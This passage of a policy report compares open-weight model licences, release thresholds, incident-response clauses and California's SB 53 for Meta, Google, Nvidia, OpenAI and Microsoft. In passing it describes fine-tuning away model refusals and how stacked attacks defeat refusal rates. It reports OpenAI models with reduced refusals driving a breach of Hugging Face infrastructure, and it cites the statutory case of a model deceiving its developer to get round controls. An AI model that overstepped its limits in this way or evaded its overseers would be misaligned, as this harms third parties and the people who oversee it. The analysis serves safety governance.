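At the end of its clause, Microsoft says it continues to weigh its safety goals against legal and privacy considerations, and chooses measures that comply with "existing law and contractual agreements". This matters particularly for open models because a model's licence is one of those agreements. If Microsoft has given everyone permission to use a model without conditions, it has also limited what it may do later.

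### Licences as the remaining lever

A licence, the legal permission that comes with the weights, can make continued use of a model unlawful. That gives the company grounds to demand that a firm stop using it or to ask a website to remove a copy, but a licence can't switch the model off. Simkin and colleagues list licences among Nvidia's safety measures, noting that legal terms can prohibit certain uses of a model.

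Older licences from Meta, Google and Nvidia gave them grounds to act. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* makes an acceptable use policy part of the contract. If a user breaks the terms, Meta can end the agreement, and the user must then delete the model. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) likewise binds anyone who accesses or uses Llama 4. Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* page gives separate contacts for risky output, security problems and policy violations, including an email address for unlicensed uses of Llama. Outsiders could therefore report misuse and Meta could enforce its terms, but it didn't promise to do so.

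Google claimed broader powers in its terms for Gemma models before Gemma 4. It could end the agreement for a breach, and it reserved a right to restrict use remotely if it reasonably believed that someone was breaking the terms. It isn't clear how Google could do this with a downloaded model, which can run without contacting Google. Google could probably use this right only where the model ran on a service that it or a cooperating host controlled.

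Nvidia's licence deals most directly with safeguards. Under the *Open Model License Agreement* (24 October 2025 version), a user who bypasses or weakens a safety guardrail in the model without a "substantially similar" replacement automatically loses all rights, even if Nvidia doesn't notice or send a letter. The licensed material includes the model's weights, so fine-tuning away the refusals would plausibly trigger the clause, though the parties could argue about which replacement is appropriate for a given use. Users must also follow Nvidia's Trustworthy AI terms. If Nvidia changes the licence to comply with a law or regulation, they must accept the change or stop using the model. That last clause is the closest thing to a recall in any of these documents, though it would work only on users who comply.

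### How the newest releases dropped these terms

Seven weeks later, on 15 December 2025, Nvidia released the first Nemotron 3 model under a different licence. Nvidia (2025) grants "irrevocable" permission that ends only if the user sues someone for patent or copyright infringement over the model or its output. The new licence drops the guardrail clause, the ethics terms and the duty to accept updates. Users must still obey trade and export laws, which restrict some destinations and end uses.

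Nvidia then simplified its terms again. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that supports open-source projects, announced on 28 May that Nvidia would use the foundation's OpenMDW-1.1 licence for future Nemotron models and three other families. Nvidia confirms on its site that the licence applies to Nemotron 3 Ultra and every Nemotron 3.5 model, and that Nemotron 3 Nano and Super kept their existing licences. Nvidia's *nemotron 3.5 lightning 30b a3b* (2026), the card for a model it released on 11 August, also lists OpenMDW-1.1.

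Under the previous version of the licence, reproduced in SPDX's public catalogue as *OpenMDW License Agreement v1.0*, the user may "deal in the Model Materials without restriction". Version 1.1 made one substantive change, which the Linux Foundation attributed to feedback from corporate legal teams. Users already lost their rights if they sued claiming that the model infringes a patent, and they now also lose them if they sue claiming that it infringes copyright, according to *For Approval*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's mailing list. A newspaper that uses Nemotron and sues Nvidia over articles in the training data could therefore lose its licence, while a fraudster who uses the same model to write scam messages would keep it. Criminal law still applies to the fraudster, but Nvidia has no breach of contract to act on.

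Meta and Google have both moved towards the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no list of prohibited uses. Gemma 4 uses it, and so does Meta's Muse Glimmer, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). The model host Baseten also mentions a usage policy for Glimmer on its page *Meta AI*, but nothing from Meta confirms it. The licence for Muse Spark Open, which matters more because that model is more capable, is unconfirmed.

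OpenAI and Microsoft have used permissive licences for the models discussed here from the start. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0 with a separate usage policy. Apache 2.0 gives OpenAI no right to end a licence for misuse, so any such right would have to come from the policy. Microsoft's Phi-4 is under the MIT licence, which only requires people who pass the model on to include the licence text and notices. Microsoft promises documentation with "details of prohibited uses" for models under its framework, but under an MIT licence that list would only be advice.

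| Models | Licence | Limits on use | What ends the user's rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 | Meta's own | Acceptable use policy | Meta may end them for a breach |
| Muse Glimmer | Apache 2.0 | None in the licence | A patent lawsuit ends patent rights |
| Gemma 3 | Google's own | Prohibited-use policy | Google may end them for a breach |
| Gemma 4 31B | Apache 2.0 | None in the licence | A patent lawsuit ends patent rights |
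| gpt-oss | Apache 2.0 and a usage policy | Set by the policy, not the licence | A patent lawsuit ends patent rights; effect of breaking the policy unconfirmed |
| Phi-4 | MIT | None | No event named |
| Models under Nvidia's October 2025 licence | Nvidia's own | Trustworthy AI terms; guardrail rule | Bypassing a guardrail, or a patent or copyright lawsuit |
| Nemotron 3 Nano and Super | Nvidia's own, December 2025 | Trade and export laws | A patent or copyright lawsuit |
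| Nemotron 3 Ultra and Nemotron 3.5 | OpenMDW-1.1 | None | A patent or copyright lawsuit |

Simkin and colleagues wrote Nvidia's framework in August 2025, before both of the later Nemotron licences. Its latest known version still lists licence terms as a way to bar prohibited applications, but the licences of the newest Nemotron models no longer do this. Nvidia hasn't broken a promise, because the framework says only that models "may" be barred from such applications through their licences.

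### The case for permissive licences

The change makes sense for companies that build on open models, because they have to check every licence. The Linux Foundation argues that custom terms with usage restrictions made this harder. A legal department has to check a standard licence only once. Developers welcomed the change too. When Glimmer came out, Willison (2026) praised its "clean" licence in *Introducing Muse Glimmer* and called the old Llama licences "janky".

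Permanent terms are themselves a benefit to users. Nvidia offers Nemotron to organisations that want to run models on their own hardware, even on networks with no outside connection. A hospital or government office that does this wants to know that the supplier can't change the terms in three years, and a right to restrict the model remotely would undermine that assurance. *Why We Built the OpenMDW License* makes the related point that users can pass on a model's outputs free of any licence obligations.

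Licence restrictions can also penalise legitimate researchers. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI removed the model's refusals to measure how dangerous it could become. Under Nvidia's October 2025 licence, an outside researcher who ran the same test on an Nvidia model without adding a replacement guardrail might lose the right to use it. A terrorist group would ignore the clause, and a company would find it difficult to enforce when it doesn't know who the user is. It is also legally unsettled whether copyright protects model weights.

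A company that wants the "open source" label has less freedom to restrict use, because the Open Source Initiative's definition doesn't allow a licence to exclude fields of use. Even a ban on weapons work would rule out approval. In *For Approval*, Dolan (2026) sought that approval for OpenMDW-1.1 in August on behalf of the Linux Foundation.

These arguments are strong for individual users and weaker for businesses. A licence was never likely to stop a secretive attacker, but it could reach a company that sells access to an uncensored copy, because that company can be identified and has customers and money to lose. The old Llama licence gave Meta a contract to enforce against such a host, and Nvidia's clause went further by automatically ending the host's rights. Under the new licences, the developer can ask the host to stop but has no contractual way to force it to. It is unconfirmed how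 often developers used the older rights against dangerous misuse, so the practical loss may be small.

A narrower licence term could keep most of both benefits. It could exempt individuals and researchers but require large commercial hosts to act on a safety notice within perhaps 30 days, by switching to a corrected version or adding a filter. The Llama 3.2 licence already had extra commercial terms based on the number of monthly users. A licence with this requirement wouldn't be open source by the Open Source Initiative's definition. But it would give the warnings discussed above some force, and it would be the closest available thing to containment for the companies that handle most requests to open models.

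### The response clauses under the five questions

The last column of the table covers copies that other people hold. Microsoft has two rows because its promise to pause is separate from its incident process. The table leaves out licence terms because they bind the user and none of these companies promises to enforce them.

| Company and clause | Trigger | Action | Deadline | Public output | Possible once the weights are out |
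| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta: incident response program | Yes, a "critical" incident, undefined | Reporting, "as appropriate" | No | No | Yes, for reporting |
| OpenAI: AI Safety Incident Response Plan | Yes, an AI safety incident as the internal plan defines it | Yes, investigation; containment "if necessary" | Only where a law sets one | No | Investigation in part, reporting yes, containment hardly |
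| Microsoft: investigation, reports and remediation | Yes, a serious or critical incident | Yes, though reports are "as appropriate" | No | No, though customer documentation "may" change | Investigation in part, reporting yes, remediation hardly |
| Microsoft: pause in deployment | Yes, a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate | Yes | No | In part, if a download page disappears | Stops new downloads only |
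| Google: response to harm from Gemma | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Nvidia: rollback, withdrawal, drills, warnings, deletion | No, only loose conditions such as "severe risk" | No, a list of options | No | In part, if Nvidia uses its security bulletin | Warnings and drills only |

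## What each company promises about its next release

A company can't take back a model that people have downloaded, but it still controls the next one. It can delay the new model, train it differently, keep the weights on its own servers or cancel it. The answer to the fifth question, whether the company can still carry out its promise, is therefore yes for every promise about the next release. It is harder to determine whether anything the company learns about the old model has to affect its decision about the new one.

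The same hypothetical case applies to all five companies. A university group spends a few thousand dollars fine-tuning a company's open model, and the altered model helps students with dangerous laboratory work far better than the company expected from its pre-release test. The company plans to release a stronger open model in six months.

### How a finding reaches Meta's next decision

Meta rates a model's risk before adding safeguards, then judges the residual risk that remains with them in place. This second judgement, Meta writes, "incorporates information about evaluations and reported incidents from other relevant models". The university's result would qualify as an evaluation even if nobody had yet used the altered model for harm. In 2025, Meta listed the risk assessment, the test results and the safeguards as inputs, and did not mention incidents. Meta now commits to using such evidence,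 though it decides which models are "relevant" and how much the evidence counts.

Meta could also end up retesting Muse Spark Open when it plans the model's successor. For each new frontier model, Meta picks a "reference class" of comparable models, its own and other companies', evaluates them and reports the results in the new model's preparedness report. Including Muse Spark Open in that class would normally mean testing it again, which Meta's clauses about released models don't require. Readers of the report could see whether Meta had done so. But Meta chooses the class, and it might test the original weights but not the university's version.

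Meta also promises to revise its framework in response to how deployed models behave. Both versions include the sentence "We will update our Framework based on these observations". A revision affects every later model, so it could matter more than a single risk judgement, but outsiders can't trace a change back to an observation. Meta promises to justify each change, but its 2026 change log doesn't name any incident or finding behind the changes it lists.

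After the residual-risk judgement, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk asks for more tests, requires more safeguards or approves the model. Refusal is not a listed option, though withholding approval has the same effect.

### Meta's thresholds in 2025 and 2026

Meta's risk levels determine how a bad result affects a release. In April 2026, Meta changed the tests for those levels and their consequences.

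| Level | Test in 2025 | Measure in 2025 | Test in 2026 | Measure in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critical | Would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta can't mitigate the risk in the planned deployment | "Stop development" | Continued development could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta can't mitigate the risk | "Develop with Mitigations" |
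| High | Provides significant uplift towards a threat scenario | "Do not release" | Deployment could substantially contribute to a threat scenario | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Moderate (2026: moderate or lower) | Provides no significant uplift | "Release" | Could not substantially contribute | "Deploy" |

The change was partly a retreat, as the labels suggest. In 2025 Meta promised that if a model appeared critical, it would pause development while it investigated and limit access to a small number of experts. Meta also wrote that it "will not release the frontier AI externally" if a model rated high. Under the 2026 table, development of a critical model can proceed if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", which the table does not define. The table also replaces the limit on who may use the model with "heightened access controls".

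However, less changed than the labels suggest. Under the old "Do not release", Meta had to reduce the risk to moderate and could then release the model. The old "Stop" applied only until Meta found adequate mitigations. Meta could also look for further barriers between the threat scenario and the catastrophe, add them to the framework as new scenarios and reassess the model, which could lower its rating from critical to high. The 2026 procedure for critical models has no such step. Its explanatory text is also stricter than its table, because under the text Meta continues development only after validating safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

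The change can also be read as lowering Meta's threshold for concern. Under the 2025 definition, a model uniquely enabled a scenario only if the scenario would not occur without "this particular model". If a rival's open model could do the same job, neither model would meet that definition, but both could be material factors under the 2026 test. Meta also made some of the scenarios easier to meet. The attack on a corporate network once had to beat a fully patched system with the best available protection. It now has to beat only the protection typical of that kind of environment, though it must also cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss.

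The lower threshold matters mainly at the critical level. In its change log, Meta describes "substantially contribute" as replacing "uniquely enable" at both the high and critical levels, but the 2025 test for high was already "significant uplift". It isn't clear that "substantially contribute" covers many more models than "significant uplift" did, and Meta quantifies neither.

So Meta probably counts more models as dangerous than it did, but it forbids less outright. That can be sensible for a hosted model, because good safeguards reduce the risk and Meta can repair them. For an open model, the change means Meta relies more on safeguards that a downloader can remove.

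### What Meta's next open model has to pass

Meta's tests depend on how it plans to release the model. For a hosted model, it considers attackers who use the best known techniques but can only send requests. For open weights, it adds the retraining attacks and the worst-case fine-tuning test described earlier. If the model's risk stays moderate or lower, Meta can release the weights without specific safeguards against the catastrophic scenarios it has identified.

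The university's finding should matter most at this point. If outsiders got better performance from the last model than Meta did, Meta will probably underestimate the next one unless it adopts their method. Meta says its preparation of the test version "seeks to account for" the tools and scaffolding currently available. That gives it a reason to include the new method but does not quite oblige it to.

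A model that rates above moderate on chemical and biological risk needs evidence that it reliably refuses dangerous requests. Meta's example is the two BioTIER criteria described earlier, 80% safe answers normally and 40% under attack. The first allows unsafe answers to one in five dangerous requests even without an attack. Meta says it may raise the figures where a model's abilities or how it is deployed increase the risk.

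The second figure has two possible meanings. Meta requires 40% "against all adversarial attacks" in a typical portfolio. This could mean that 40% of the requests stay safe whichever attack the tester uses. Or it could mean that each attack, taken separately, leaves at least 40% safe, which is much weaker, because an attacker who fails with one technique will try the next. If five attacks each left exactly 40% safe and worked independently, the share of requests that survived all five would be:

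0.4^5 ≈ 1%

Real attacks overlap, so the share would be between 1% and 40%. Even so, a model could pass under the second meaning while a patient attacker got answers to nearly everything.

On either meaning, the figures describe the model as Meta publishes it. A model that scored 95% on BioTIER and one that scored 80% would probably both end up near zero once someone had trained the refusals away. The refusal rate is still some help in judging the risk from impulsive users and from the many people who run a model unaltered, but it is almost no help in judging the risk from a determined group.

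Meta's rules, taken together, are stricter than its sample figures. Meta won't deploy a model that rates high on chemical and biological risk without "strong additional evidence" that its safeguards withstand attack well enough to bring the risk down to moderate or lower. If Meta tests an open model with attacks that include further training, ordinary refusal training will fail and Meta can't release the weights. If it tests only with prompts, the model can pass, but Meta will have left out the attackers it says it considers for open releases.

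Meta has some room between these outcomes, because it may take into account the money, computing power and laboratory equipment an attacker needs. It could argue that retraining is possible but too hard for the low-skilled groups in its scenarios. That argument is weak for refusals, and it no longer holds once someone else posts an altered copy that is ready to use. How Meta decided this for Muse Spark Open is unconfirmed.

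Changes to the training data are harder to undo than refusals. Simkin and colleagues write that Nvidia filters out training examples that could make misuse more likely, such as known images of child sexual abuse. A developer could also filter out the most dangerous parts of biology, so that an attacker would have to supply the missing knowledge as well as remove the refusals. The university's result would help the developer decide what to filter. Meta's list of biological mitigations covers safety training and refusal systems but doesn't mention filtering the training data.

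Meta's sample criteria for loss of control are at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50% on a test of misaligned behaviour in agents. They have the same weakness as the refusal rates, because further training can change how a model behaves on both tests.

Keeping the next model's weights private would avoid the problem. In 2025 Meta said it intended "to continue to openly release models". In 2026 it described sharing weights as a benefit, consistent with the framework's processes. It also promises that if a model reaches its cyber threshold, it will consider giving defenders access that attackers don't get. Meta could therefore keep the next model's weights private without contradicting its framework, but no finding about an earlier model obliges it to.

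### Pauses and staged releases

Microsoft has the firmest pause clause. It promises to pause development and deployment if it can't sufficiently mitigate a risk. The promise also covers risks first seen in earlier models, so the university's finding could trigger a pause if the successor had the same weakness. But Microsoft decides what counts as sufficient, and if the model didn't appear in June, outsiders couldn't tell whether it was paused, late or unprofitable.

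Before a release, Microsoft's staff argue to the executives responsible for AI governance that mitigations have brought the model to low or medium risk, that its marginal benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the mitigations and documentation allow a secure and trustworthy deployment. None of these arguments concerns what happened to the previous model. Microsoft does promise to review serious incidents and change its practices afterward, which could indirectly affect the next release. An academic demonstration that harmed nobody might not count as an incident, but Microsoft also follows outside research when it looks for new kinds of risk.

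Microsoft also uses phased release "as appropriate" for models with novel or advanced capabilities, which can mean giving trusted users access first. This is most valuable for open weights, because their public release can't be undone. A hosted trial would show how people misuse the model through prompts, but not what they could do by retraining it. To learn that, Microsoft would have to let some testers fine-tune the model, and a tester who has the weights could leak them.

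Meta seems to have hosted Muse Spark 1.2 before releasing its weights in October. Meta promises that a preparedness report will include evidence of risks from any deployments before the report's publication. If the framework covers the open release, the report should include what Meta learned about risks while hosting the model before that release. Companies can collect this evidence more easily than any other kind discussed in this section.

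OpenAI restricts release mainly by capability. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it doesn't deploy a model that reaches "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risk of severe harm. At the next level, "Critical", it will "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. An open model at "High" would need safeguards that still work after fine-tuning, which is probably why it mattered so much that gpt-oss-120b stayed below that level.

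The link between an earlier release and this bar is weak. OpenAI bases its thresholds on threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm, and the Safety Advisory Group approves them. In a footnote, OpenAI calls past deployments "an important source of information about existing risks" and adds that new kinds of risk may need safeguards before any harm has occurred, but the footnote doesn't oblige OpenAI to act on a particular finding. In the university case, the useful response would be to add the group's method to the next worst-case fine-tuning test.

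OpenAI has changed its later work quickly in response to a finding. In July 2026 it disclosed that its models, running with reduced cyber refusals, had driven an attack that compromised infrastructure at Hugging Face. It promised to take its review of the incident to the Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee. A month later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI linked the incident, and early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might be "Critical" in cybersecurity, to stronger safeguards throughout training.

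OpenAI paused two weeks of reinforcement learning meant for deployment and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also made a new kind of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs. The monitoring requires roughly 20% more computing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI began the pause before it had decided whether Astra was "Critical", which was earlier than its written rule required, but it stopped only part of the work.

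This is good evidence that OpenAI will hold back a model, but weaker evidence about gpt-oss. The attack came from OpenAI's own models during its own evaluation, so OpenAI could investigate it using its own records. It would not have the same records of what a downloaded copy had done. OpenAI also said in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Whether it has published the new version is unconfirmed, so the clauses above may change or may already have changed.

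Nvidia's clauses on pausing are looser. Simkin and colleagues describe "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" and risk teams with the authority to intervene in launch decisions, but the paper gives no conditions under which the teams must use that authority. Gradual access is also optional, since Nvidia "can" start with a limited audience and widen it as it understands the risks better.

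Under Nvidia's rule on repeated assessments, described earlier, the next version needs stricter approval only if the model's risk class goes up. Past harm doesn't count towards the class, so a model that had contributed to ten serious incidents would keep its class unless those incidents revealed a capability Nvidia hadn't known about. Its hazard scores would go up, but Nvidia sets no score at which it must delay a release.

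One Nvidia promise has both a trigger and a definite action. When a model shows frontier capabilities before deployment, Nvidia will "initially restrict access to model weights to essential personnel". The company had no frontier models under development when Simkin and colleagues wrote this. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B-A55B* (2026) has since described an open model released on 4 June 2026 as "frontier-scale", though this may be marketing and not a finding under the framework. If the restriction did apply, it ended by release day at the latest. The clause sets no minimum period or test for lifting it.

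### The next Gemma

It is unconfirmed whether Google's Frontier Safety Framework covers Gemma. Under the framework, Google assesses a new frontier model before its first release against critical capability levels, the points at which a model could contribute to severe harm. For models "not on the frontier", Google "may" run a lighter check to see whether the full assessment is necessary. The next Gemma could plausibly enter the process through that check, if Google chose to run it.

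Google also leaves the use of evidence from earlier releases optional. It reviews what it learns from monitoring released models "as appropriate" and says it will "strive to learn" from it. It may test more often, or move the warning levels that precede a critical one, if progress suggests that its safety margin is too thin, as the university's result would.

If a model reaches a critical level for misuse, Google has to judge the residual risk acceptable before an external release. It weighs considerations "such as" the effectiveness of the safeguards, the scope of the deployment, what other public models can do, and the history and severity of related events. Past incidents are only one example on this list, and they don't enter this judgement if the model stays below the thresholds.

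Google also has a provision for open weights. A model at a critical level normally needs strong protection against theft of its weights, but Google can instead decide that the "benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". Read literally, this replaces only the security condition, so a dangerous Gemma model would still need safeguards that brought the risk of harm to an acceptable level. The passage gives no method for weighing benefits against risks, and Google concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judges the update an improvement overall but criticises its reliance on internal judgement.

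### Open models already available as a baseline

A model's danger depends partly on what people could already do without it, and the companies choose different points of comparison.

Microsoft considers the uplift a model gives beyond "currently available open-weights models". Google similarly reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if other public models are as capable and have few safeguards. OpenAI measures "High" biological capability against the tools available in 2021, so newer open models don't change that threshold. Until 2026, Meta treated an outcome as in scope if nobody could achieve it with existing tools and resources, which could include other AI models. It now asks what people could do with those tools "but without access to general-purpose AI".

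As an exception to its fixed baseline, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided overall risk doesn't increase, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI used similar reasoning when it compared gpt-oss with other open models.

The moving baseline makes sense because, if anyone can already download an equally capable model, withholding a new one deprives honest users of it without preventing misuse. But a fair comparison needs more than equal test scores. A small model that runs on one consumer graphics card can give real uplift over a huge one with the same score, because many more people can run it.

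The bigger problem is that the baseline moves with each release. Suppose the best open model scores 40 on a test of dangerous knowledge, experts score 60, and companies release any model that adds fewer than 5 points to the best one available. Five releases that each add 4 points would bring open models to expert level without any company breaking its rule. If the baseline had stayed at 40, the second release would have failed because it scores 8 points higher.

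Microsoft doesn't exclude its own models from the baseline, and Google doesn't clearly exclude its own either. In the university case, the altered copy of the old model therefore becomes part of the baseline, so the successor adds less to what people can already get and is easier to justify. A company could avoid this by excluding its own earlier releases from the baseline or by fixing a date for it, as OpenAI does.

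### Required and permitted evidence

The table shows where evidence about an earlier model can enter the decision on a later one.

| Company | Point of entry | Must the company use the evidence? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | Judgement of residual risk | Yes, but Meta picks the relevant models and the weight |
| Meta | Revision of the framework | Yes, but with no link to a particular release |
| Microsoft | After-action review of a serious incident | Yes, but the case for the next release needn't mention it |
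| OpenAI | Threat models behind the thresholds | No, though OpenAI calls past deployments an important source |
| Google | Monitoring of released models; history of related events | No ("as appropriate", "such as"), and coverage of Gemma is unconfirmed |
| Nvidia | Repeated assessment after a severe or frequent hazard | Yes for the product concerned, but incidents alone don't raise its risk class |

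Meta comes closest to a requirement, but it could still record the university's finding, give it little weight and go ahead with the release. A stronger clause would require a company to test its new model against every published attack that had beaten the safeguards of its last open model or exceeded that model's worst-case estimate, and to report the results in the new model card. People publish attacks constantly, so the company might reasonably stop collecting them three months before release. Each release would trigger the tests and set their deadline, and anyone could compare the card with the published attacks.

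## Who can check these promises and penalise a breach

Anyone can check a few of these promises online. Regulators can check more, but mostly for models that a law covers. Meta's promises are the easiest to start with because several depend on releases the public can see.

### Meta's record on reports

Meta owed no preparedness report for Muse Glimmer, the small open model it released in August. Meta explains in *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the model card for the compressed versions, that it doesn't count Glimmer as Frontier AI because the model is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta assessed Glimmer anyway, "as a matter of prudence", and rated it moderate or lower in all three risk areas. It has not promised to update that assessment.

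Only one of the three ratings, the one for chemistry and biology, comes from tests that Meta ran on Glimmer. Meta reports six benchmarks of scientific knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. Glimmer scored below Kimi K3, a larger open model, on all six, though only narrowly on ProtocolQA (80.2% against 81.9%). It scored below Gemma 4 31B on four and above it on two. Meta reasonably concluded that Glimmer was unlikely to enable new threats.

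Meta inferred Glimmer's cyber and loss-of-control ratings, on the grounds that Glimmer is broadly weaker than Muse Spark 1.0, which had the same ratings. Muse Spark 1.0 was a hosted model, though, so its ratings didn't require the retraining tests that Meta's framework adds for open weights. Glimmer is probably still low-risk, but the hosted model's ratings can't establish what a retrained copy of the smaller Glimmer could do.

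Muse Spark Open matters more because it is probably Frontier AI. When Meta released the weights on 15 October, it put detailed results in the model card and wrote that a full evaluation report would be "available soon". It is unconfirmed whether that report has since appeared. If it is still missing in December, about two months will have passed since the release. Meta's framework promises the report in a "timely manner" but sets no deadline.

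Meta has published full reports on several hosted models:

| Release | How people get it | What Meta published |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Muse Spark | Hosted | A full report, which Meta presented with its new framework on 8 April 2026 |
| Muse Spark Contemplating | Hosted | A separate report |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Hosted | A full report dated 9 July 2026 |
| Muse Glimmer | Open weights | Ratings in the model card; no report owed |
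| Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | Hosted | Full report promised "soon" in October 2026 |
| Muse Spark Open | Open weights | Results in the model card; full report promised "soon" |

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* covers the evidence behind the launch decision, including Meta's security for the weights. Meta also published the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* on a reasoning mode, built on Muse Spark, in which several agents work on one problem. It did so even though it found that the risk ratings were unchanged, which shows that Meta can do more than the minimum. Releasing the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 changed the risk more fundamentally, so that release deserves at least as full a report. The delay isn't limited to open models, since Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) also announced two hosted models with a report to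 follow.

Readers can check a report's contents as well as its existence. In its framework, Meta promises to:

- list and justify the attacks it used on the biological safeguards
- describe the time and resources it spent on drawing out the model's abilities
- describe the access it gave to outside evaluators
- explain redactions as far as it safely can

For Muse Spark Open, the part on attackers who retrain the model is the one to read first. Meta also promises, again without a deadline, to publish a "model spec" describing how it intends each Frontier AI model to behave, and then to report how well the model follows it.

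It is less clear which version of the framework readers should use for these checks. The August card for Glimmer uses the old name, Advanced AI Scaling Framework, but Meta's announcements of Muse Wonder and Muse Spark Open call it the "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", as a newspaper had reported. Meta therefore changed at least the name between August and October. Whether it also changed the text is unconfirmed. If it did, its own rules require it to give readers a justification, and some of the Meta clauses quoted in earlier sections may be out of date.

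### Review dates and later evidence

Meta released its framework in February 2025 and the successor fourteen months later, in April 2026. That gap broke no promise, because in the 2025 text Meta set no interval for updates and only expected to make them as the technology and its own understanding developed. The same gap after the 2026 version would be a breach under the stricter of its two passages on updates, in which Meta promises one at least every twelve months.

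Microsoft's change log lists revisions in February 2025 and February 2026, which is consistent with its promise of a discussion every twelve months. Google replaced version 3.0 of its framework within about seven months of publishing it. Nvidia promises regular review but gives no dates that an outsider could check, so an outsider could find an unannounced revision only by comparing saved copies of the file.

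Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) contains more evidence about work before release than after it. Eight pages cover release decisions, and two cover mapping, measuring and managing risks afterwards. The report's summary of the year from July 2025 to June 2026 counts nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features and more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses, all before release. The summary does not count the six-monthly retests that Microsoft's framework promises, though Microsoft describes a shift away from "point-in-time assessments toward continuous governance".

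Microsoft also reports that in 2025 it wrote formal response playbooks on 13 topics and processed more than 11,000 submissions to the Microsoft Security Response Center. These are signs of a working system, and the playbooks give some substance to the framework's one-sentence response clause. But the centre takes vulnerability reports about all kinds of Microsoft products, so most of the 11,000 may have nothing to do with AI. Microsoft doesn't break the total down by model, so readers can't tell whether any of the reports were about a fine-tuned copy of Phi.

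The remaining public check is to look for revised model cards in the edit histories on Hugging Face. Most edits concern installation and formatting, but a useful one would add a dated risk result that the developer obtained after release, such as a new worst-case fine-tuning score. It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or Nvidia has done this for gpt-oss, Gemma, Phi or Nemotron. None of them promised to, so an unchanged card isn't a breach.

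One of those formatting edits shows how a safety correction could work. Early Glimmer files for llama.cpp, a program that runs models on ordinary computers, had a faulty template, the text that wraps each request to the model. The fault could give the model conflicting instructions about how much to reason. Meta corrected the template and added a two-sentence notice to the download page telling people with the old files to download them again. The page showed about 137,000 downloads in the preceding month. The notice wouldn't reach everyone who had the faulty file, and anyone who wanted to keep that file could ignore it, but it would at least reach developers who came back for instructions.

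### What California and New York add

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It puts the main duties on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model above the act's compute threshold and that had, with their affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue the year before. All five companies meet the revenue test. There is little public information about which of them have trained a large enough model, although OpenAI and Microsoft wrote or revised their frameworks with the act in mind.

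Under the act, a large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. This is the act's biggest effect on the clauses in this report, because it means a company can be punished for breaking its own commitments. The developer must also review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. Microsoft's and OpenAI's 30-day promises therefore largely repeat the law. Meta wrote only "timely", but it has the same 30-day limit if the act covers it.

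Only the state attorney general can sue under these provisions, and can ask a court for up to $1 million per violation. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion, or $1 million roughly every three minutes. The fine alone would not hurt Meta, but a finding that it had broken its own safety framework would hurt it with customers and other regulators.

Enforcement also depends on a framework's wording. A company that says it "may" do something does not breach its framework by not doing it. Where a company promised to act "as appropriate", the attorney general would have to persuade a court that inaction was inappropriate. The act gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because breaking a firm promise could now violate it. But the thirty-day rule discourages companies from weakening their existing text, because they have to publish the change and justify it.

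A separate rule bans materially false or misleading statements about how a large developer follows its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This rule may prove more useful than the compliance duty. When Meta released Muse Spark Open, it said the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". An investigator could compare that sentence with Meta's internal test results without having to decide what "promptly" means.

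The act also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The act lists four kinds of incident, and most fit a hosted or secret model better than an open one:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals the weights without authorisation, and a person dies or is injured. With an open model, everyone is authorised to have the weights.
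- Harm results from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

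The second kind can cover downloaded copies, because the act counts giving a model to others for use or modification as deployment. But the 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, and the act doesn't specify how hard developers must look. Members of the public can also report incidents to the state, which is valuable for open models because a victim or security researcher may know about an incident before the developer does.

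The public will see little of this, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law and the Office of Emergency Services is to publish only an anonymised, aggregated summary each year from 2027. Employees are the other source of information. The act protects staff who work on these risks from retaliation, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly updates. In April 2026, three months after this duty began, Meta described its channel as still in development, although its existing complaint policy may have been enough to comply.

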